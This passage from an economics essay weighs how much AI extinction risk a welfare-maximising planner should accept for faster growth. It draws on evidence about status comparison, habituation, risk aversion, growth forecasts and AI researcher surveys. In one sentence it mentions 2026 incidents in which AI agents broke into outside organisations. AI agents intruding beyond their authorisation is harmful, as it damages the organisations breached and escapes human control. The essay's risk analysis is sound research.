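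Under the formula above, a person is indifferent between these societies when s is exactly one-third, since the second doubles the person's own income but makes others' incomes eight times higher. An even split therefore suggests a median s of about one-third, at which Jones's planner would use AI for ten years. The question was hypothetical, though, and respondents may not have fully believed that prices would be the same, since in real life being richer than one's neighbours helps to buy a house near a good school.

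Ronald Wendner and Lawrence Goulder judged in 2008 that most estimates of s lay between 0.2 and 0.4. Across that range, the period of AI use worth accepting varies from 25 years to none.

Reported happiness gives higher estimates of s. Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) matched Americans' answers over several years with average earnings in their area. People with the same income were less happy where others earned more, and a rise in neighbours' earnings did about as much harm as an equal fall in one's own income. Taken literally, that makes s close to 1, so raising everyone's income would add almost nothing to happiness. Luttmer followed the same people over time, which helped him rule out that unhappier people move to richer areas. But surveys measure a person's own income with error, which makes it look less important than it is and so exaggerates s. Higher local earnings can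 also raise rents, which would make people worse off even if they didn't compare themselves with their neighbours.

The effect of other people's income also depends on the size of the area. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used American Gallup surveys and found that people were better off in a richer ZIP code but worse off in a richer metropolitan area, given their own income. Rich neighbours may pay for better parks and schools, or lead people to expect higher incomes themselves, while a rich region raises the cost of living. A single estimate of s combines these influences with any direct effect of comparison.

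Lotteries avoid some of these problems because chance decides who gets richer. Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode at random and gives cash and a new BMW to participants who live there. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, found that non-participants who lived next door to winners had more or better cars than other non-participants. Most winners of a BMW sold it, so the neighbours were probably not just copying that car. This is good evidence that people respond to what their neighbours have, but it doesn't give a value of s, because buying a newer car doesn't show that someone feels poorer. Neighbours of winners did not report being less happy, but winners did not report being happier either, so the happiness measure may have been too crude to detect an effect.

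In 2001 Norwegian newspapers put everyone's tax records online, which made it easy to look up a neighbour's income. Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians then widened by 29 percent. If the whole increase came from comparison, comparison accounted for at least 22 percent of the new gap, which suggests an s above 0.2. The widening also suggests that s depends on how visible incomes are, so s might be higher in a future where everyone can see how the richest people live.

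### The Easterlin paradox

If s is high, people in a growing country should become less satisfied with any given income, and average satisfaction should rise slowly or not at all. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported such a pattern. Richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but average happiness had not clearly risen since 1946, though the country had grown much richer. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. He later pointed to Japan, where income per person rose about fivefold between 1958 and 1987 with little change in reported satisfaction.

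Comparing two slopes gives a rough estimate of s. If satisfaction rises as fast with the logarithm of income over time as it does between people, s is zero. If it rises half as fast over time, s is a half, and if it doesn't rise over time at all, s is 1.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied than people in poorer ones, and that satisfaction rose with income about as steeply between countries as between individuals within a country. They also found that Japan's survey had changed its questions several times, and that satisfaction rose with income during periods when the questions stayed the same. The United States remained an exception because average happiness there had not risen since the early 1970s.

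Easterlin and his co-authors replied in 2010, using data from 37 countries, that happiness and income move together in booms and recessions but not over periods of ten years or more. In China, income per person at least quadrupled between 1990 and 2010, yet people were no more satisfied at the end. China is a difficult test of whether comparison with others explains this, however, because many workers lost secure jobs and benefits in the 1990s. Stevenson, Wolfers and Daniel Sacks answered that satisfaction does rise as incomes grow, at about the same rate as it rises from poorer to richer people, although the estimates over time are less precise.

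The expected changes are small enough for both sides to find support. At the German slope of 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, twenty years of 2 percent growth should raise average satisfaction by 0.28 points if s is zero and by 0.14 points if s is a half. A recession or a change in question order can easily move a national average by as much as the 0.14-point difference between these predictions.

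The gap between rich and poor countries is much larger. If people compare themselves only with others in their own country, this gap is strong evidence that s isn't close to 1. But if people in poor countries also compare themselves with Americans and Europeans, people in rich countries would be more satisfied even if worldwide growth added little to satisfaction. Data from countries growing at different rates can't rule this out, and AI could raise consumption everywhere at once.

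### Getting used to one's own past

People may get used to being richer even if they never compare themselves with their neighbours. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill. Rafael Di Tella, John Haisken-DeNew and Robert MacCulloch followed several thousand Germans and estimated that about 65 percent of the first-year effect of higher income on happiness disappeared over the next four years. The effect of higher status, which they measured by job prestige, lasted longer. By contrast, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that large lottery prizes in Sweden raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading.

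Habituation can also make growth look useless in national surveys, but it affects the AI calculation differently from comparison with others. A worker who knows that the pleasure of a raise will fade asks for more money to take a dangerous job. The VSL therefore already reflects the fading, and with v still at 6, the planner would accept the same one-in-three risk. Foresight doesn't have this effect with comparison, because each worker is considering only their own raise.

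If workers don't expect the pleasure to fade, the VSL understates the value of life relative to money. If 65 percent of the pleasure faded and nobody foresaw it, the true v would be higher, at about 17, and Jones's planner would never use the AI. In the one-off gamble, a 55-fold gain would justify a 19 percent risk instead of 40 percent.

Continuing growth partly offsets habituation, because people keep consuming more than they are used to. At 10 percent growth, a person consumes about 65 percent more than five years earlier, compared with 11 percent more at today's growth rate. This benefit ends when growth stops. People born after the transition would not remember being poorer, so studies that follow adults for a few years may miss much of the long-run effect.

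### Health, leisure and land

People care more about how their consumption compares with others' for some goods than for others. A Swedish survey by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, whose abstract appears in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, found that income and cars were highly positional on average, but leisure and car safety were not. An earlier study by Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, which Overcoming Bias also quotes, found that houses and cars were more positional than holidays and insurance, but the difference was smaller because people still cared considerably about how their holidays and insurance compared with other people's.

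Given those results, the kind of benefit AI brings matters more. If AI mainly produces bigger houses and better cars, much of the gain could cancel out, while gains from shorter working hours or better health would shrink less. In Jones's growth model, even if s were 1 and extra consumption added nothing, an AI that halved mortality would still justify a 25 percent risk of extinction. Safety from extinction isn't positional either, so concern for relative consumption weakens only the case for taking the risk.

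People may also compare themselves with only a few others, such as colleagues, relatives and old classmates. If so, most people would not feel poorer when the owners of AI companies became extremely rich. But if everyone's consumption rose in step, comparing themselves with fewer people would make no difference, because those people would be richer too.

Some goods limit the benefits of growth even if nobody cares about status. A city has only so many homes beside its main park. A raise can help one household outbid others for one of them, but when everyone gets richer, prices rise and the same number of households live there. Hirsch included such goods in his argument, but economists should handle them differently from envy. Higher rents count as inflation in good price statistics, so a figure of 10 percent real growth already allows for them. Using s to reduce the value of that growth again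 would count the same loss twice.

Land could put a ceiling on log utility over very large gains, which comparison with other people can't do. Suppose people spend a tenth of their budget on land today, and doubling the rent of land relative to other prices would reduce their use of land relative to other goods by only about 30 percent. Unlimited amounts of everything else would then be worth no more than a tenfold rise in consumption, and under log utility even a singularity would justify an extinction risk of at most 28 percent. If other goods could replace land more easily, for example because virtual places became as good as real ones, the ceiling would rise or disappear.

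## The acceptable risk at the estimated values

Jones published cutoffs for his growth model only at γ = 1.01, 2 and 3, while much of the evidence puts γ between 1 and 2. His formula also works there. With his inputs (v = 6, 2 percent growth without AI, an effective discount rate of 2 percent and no medical gains), it simplifies to

risk cutoff = 1 − (6 + 1/γ) / (6 + G/(1 + (γ − 1)G))

where G is the growth rate with AI divided by the discount rate, so 10 percent growth makes G equal to 5. The two brackets are the average utility of a year without and with AI, with less weight on later years. For an immediate singularity the formula becomes

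singularity cutoff = 1/(γ(1 + 6(γ − 1)))

Apart from Jones's own results for γ = 2 and 3, the cutoffs below are plain arithmetic from these formulas.

| γ | Evidence near this value | Singularity | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working hours; corrected estimates from economics journals | 100% | 36% |
| 1.26 | Life-satisfaction surveys | 31% | 17% |
| 1.35 | Average recommendation of experts on discounting | 24% | 14% |
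| 1.5 | British estimates from taxes, saving and insurance | 17% | 10% |
| 2 | Lower end of the corrected finance estimates | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | Saving; later studies of rare disasters | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 4 | Barro's first study of rare disasters | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 7 | Upper end of the corrected finance estimates | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The acceptable risk falls fastest just above γ = 1. For a singularity, it is 93 percent at γ = 1.01, 57 percent at 1.1 and 32 percent at 1.25. Most individual surveys of life satisfaction aren't precise enough to distinguish a γ of 1 from 1.25, so the data don't show whether the acceptable risk for a singularity is close to 100 percent or less than a third.

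A planner with γ = 1.5 would still accept substantial risk. At v = 6, the singularity cutoff drops below 1 percent only when γ exceeds 4.5. At γ = 2, v would have to be about 49 for the cutoff to fall that low, which implies a VSL near $80 million. Growiec and Prettner's much lower cutoffs at γ = 1.5 and 2 come from even higher values of life.

Some estimates of γ are below 1, including Chetty's average of 0.71 from working hours and most estimates from wage premiums for dangerous work. If γ is 0.8 or less, 10 percent growth forever raises utility at least as fast as discounting shrinks it, even without a singularity. Total welfare is then infinite, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. At γ = 0.9, the planner accepts a risk of up to 56 percent. These figures are unsuitable as advice because they depend on growth continuing at 10 percent for centuries.

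### How much growth to expect

The 10 percent figure is disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they say they aren't making a forecast. Growth of 4.7 percent a year would double incomes in 15 years, while 16.6 percent would multiply them by ten.

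Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. If machines can replace workers, a shortage of labour no longer holds production back. They argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy;
- people have to keep spending heavily on the goods that machines make, even though many want personal services or things that need scarce materials;
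- there must be buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value;
- AI has to automate research well enough to make technology itself advance explosively.

They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. Growth of 12 percent would refute their argument without losing them the bet.

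The opposing case rests on models in which partial automation is enough to cause explosive growth. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulated growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Epoch's researchers were surprised by how easily the model produced such growth. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and what people then buy, both of which Moll and Imas dispute.

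British growth per person rose about 15-fold during the Industrial Revolution, from 0.07 to 1.02 percent a year, and people sometimes cite this as a precedent for a tenfold acceleration now. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, points out that growth before the Industrial Revolution varied so much that single years at ten times the average were fairly common, while such years are now much rarer. An acceleration that was equally large relative to normal year-to-year variation would take the richest economies today to only about 2.8 percent a year.

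Forecasters mostly expect growth in this lower range. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that, even if AI progressed rapidly, only the AI industry group expected growth above 4 percent a year. Leam (2026) reports in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* that Anthropic's scenarios have growth of 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent. These rates would justify extinction risks of 3, 20 and 49 percent under log utility, and 0.7, 3.4 and 5.6 percent at γ = 2. All these forecasts describe total output, while the model uses consumption per person, which could grow much more slowly than output during a boom in building data centres.

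The next table includes two paths on which growth changes after 15 years.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.26 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% forever | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% forever | 18% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| 10% for 15 years, then 2% | 13% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| 4.5% for 15 years, then 10% forever | 32% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% forever | 36% | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% forever | 56% | 23% | 13% | 6% |

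For the next decade or two, 5 percent growth is a more defensible assumption than 10 percent, and even 5 percent is above what most forecasters expect. Assuming 5 percent instead of 10 roughly halves the acceptable risk under log utility and cuts it by about a third at γ = 2. But a slow start makes little difference to a planner with log utility, who gets most of the benefit from growth in the distant future. Moll and Imas explicitly leave the economy of 2080 or 2100 out of their argument. At γ = 2, a slow start makes a large difference, because 15 years of rapid growth provide most of the benefit of a permanent acceleration.

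AI could be powerful and dangerous even if growth is slow. Moll and Imas expect the explosion in AI capabilities to continue and the economic effects to lag behind. If the danger comes from capability, society could face the risk of extinction years before it sees much of the growth.

### When γ itself is uncertain

A planner who doesn't know γ could average expected utility over its possible values. Suppose log utility and γ = 2 are equally likely. In the one-off gamble, life today scores 6 under both. Life after a 55-fold rise in consumption scores 10 under log utility and just under 7 at γ = 2. The average is 8.5, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.5, or 29 percent. That is about twice the acceptable risk if γ were known to be 2.

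In the growth model, the same even split gives a cutoff of 24 percent extinction risk for 10 percent growth. A planner who knew that γ was about 1.12 would accept the same risk. Averaging the utilities therefore justifies a much higher risk than using the average γ of 1.5, which gives a cutoff of 10 percent. The low value of γ counts for more in the average because the outcome affects utility more under that value.

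The planner is more cautious when it can stop part-way. In Jones's year-by-year model, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the evenly split planner runs the AI for about ten years at a total risk of 10 percent, compared with 40 years and 33 percent under log utility. It stops sooner because the early years of growth are valuable whichever γ is right, while later years are worth having only if utility is close to logarithmic.

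If log utility has any weight, the average utility of infinite consumption is infinite. A planner who is 99 percent sure that γ is 2, and puts the other 1 percent on log utility, would therefore accept any risk short of certain extinction to get infinite consumption. For a finite gain, the same planner would accept a 50 percent risk only if consumption rose by a factor with more than 200 digits.

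This may happen even if γ is certain to be above 1. If γ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, utility has a finite ceiling at every possible value, but the ceilings near γ = 1 are so high that their average is infinite. Ruling out values between 1 and 1.1 lowers the singularity cutoff in the growth model from 100 to 22 percent. With 10 percent growth instead of a singularity, the cutoff is only 14 percent, even when γ can be anywhere from 1 to 2.

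### Putting two utility functions on one scale

These averages require both utility functions to use the same unit. Multiplying every utility in the γ = 2 function by ten doesn't change which choices are best under that function alone, but it gives the function ten times as much weight in an average with log utility. The 29 percent figure comes from setting the utility of life today to 6 under both functions, which also makes an extra dollar worth the same under both to someone with today's average consumption.

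The acceptable risk depends on the consumption level at which an extra dollar is assumed to be worth the same under both functions. Moving that level to a tenth of today's average divides the γ = 2 utilities by ten and raises the acceptable risk for the 55-fold gain from 29 to 38 percent. Moving it to ten times today's average lowers the acceptable risk to 17 percent.

Philosophers have studied this problem mainly as a question about how to act when unsure which ethical theory is right. Andrew Sepielli suggested in 2009 setting the exchange rate by finding a comparison on which the theories agree. The difference between an ordinary life today and death is a good candidate, because the VSL gives evidence about it at the income where most of the data come from. But agreement that a year of life is worth six years of consumption fixes only a ratio within each function, and treating the two lives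 as equally good is a further assumption.

Another proposal gives both functions the same distance between the worst and best outcomes. With extinction at 0 and the 55-fold gain at 1, life today scores 0.60 under log utility and 0.86 at γ = 2, and the acceptable risk is 27 percent. For infinite consumption, the acceptable risk is 57 percent, so log utility no longer determines the answer alone. The method's weakness is that its answer depends on which outcomes the planner lists. If the planner adds a singularity, even one that nobody can bring about, log utility has to fit an infinite range between 0 and 1. All finite gains then count for practically nothing under log utility, and the acceptable risk for the 55-fold gain drops to 14 percent.

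Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord prefer to equalise the variance of each theory's scores, which they argue gives every theory equal influence. With extinction, life today and life after the gamble as the three outcomes, this method gives an acceptable extinction risk of 28 percent for the 55-fold gain and 56 percent for infinite consumption. These figures also depend on which outcomes are included and how they are weighted.

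A planner can avoid the problem by not averaging. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended acting on whichever theory one finds most credible. Alternatively, the planner could choose the option that is better under most of the possible values of γ. If those values were 1, 1.26, 1.5, 2 and 3, counted equally, the planner would accept infinite consumption at any extinction risk up to 25 percent in the one-off gamble. This rule needs no common scale, but it can accept a gamble that is slightly better than declining under three values and much worse under the other two.

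Which approach makes sense depends on what the uncertainty is about. If γ describes how much better people's lives become as they consume more, wellbeing is in principle a common unit, so averaging is reasonable even though nobody can measure wellbeing well. If γ expresses an ethical view about inequality, there may be no common unit. Either way, a planner who averages should be wary of conclusions that come mostly from the possibility that γ is almost exactly 1.

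### What surveys say about the risk

In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, part of a series begun in 2016, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the average 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results appeared in September 2026, but the 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations. In the 2023 round, the median was 5 percent and the average 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

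According to figures quoted by the commentator Hanania, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. For each of these risks, the table gives the highest γ at which the gamble in Jones's growth model is still worth taking.

| Risk of extinction | 5% growth | 10% growth | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lower quartile) | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
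| 5% (median in 2023) | 1.65 | 1.98 | 2.29 |
| 10% (median in 2024) | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| 18.3% (average in 2024) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.46 |
| 25% (upper quartile) | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.33 |

At the median risk and 5 percent growth, AI is worth adopting only if γ is 1.24 or less, which is almost exactly the value from life-satisfaction surveys. At the average risk, AI is not quite worth adopting even with log utility (γ = 1). A planner who trusts all the respondents equally should use the average, because expected utility is linear in probability. The average is sensitive to a minority of very high answers, but those answers may be right.

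All of this assumes that AI brings no medical gains. If it also halved mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 and 10 percent growth would be 29 percent, above every risk in the table.

The survey question also differs from the planner's. The 10 percent may overstate the risk of extinction because it includes futures in which people lose control but stay alive, which may be less bad. But the question also covers futures in which AI never becomes very powerful and so brings neither disaster nor rapid growth. If there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, a 50 percent chance of 10 percent growth and a 40 percent chance that little changes, then the risk excluding the futures with little change is 10 out of 60, or 17 percent. That is about the cutoff at γ = 1.26.

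The question also doesn't specify a deadline or what people do to prevent a disaster. A respondent may answer 5 percent because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI, and that answer wouldn't be evidence that unrestricted AI is safe enough.

No single figure deserves much weight. Only about 10 percent of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey responded, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Small differences in wording can also change the answers. In the peer-reviewed account of the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the 2024 survey, the expected date was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation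 of every occupation. Those two events sound nearly the same, and the gap between their dates makes it hard to be confident in answers about something as remote from experience as extinction.

Audiences with a special interest in the subject give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk* asked people at a public event at Harvard a version of the same question, with the added condition that AI development is "unimpeded". The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. A 50 percent risk is above the log-utility cutoff for 10 percent growth. But people who attend an event on AI and extinction are probably more worried than most, so their answers are weak evidence of what other people think.

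In a survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most national security experts put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would accept for the sake of leading the world in AI. The survey had 111 respondents, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The level they would accept is the closest these surveys come to a risk cutoff, but it concerns leadership over rival countries rather than higher consumption, and a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction.
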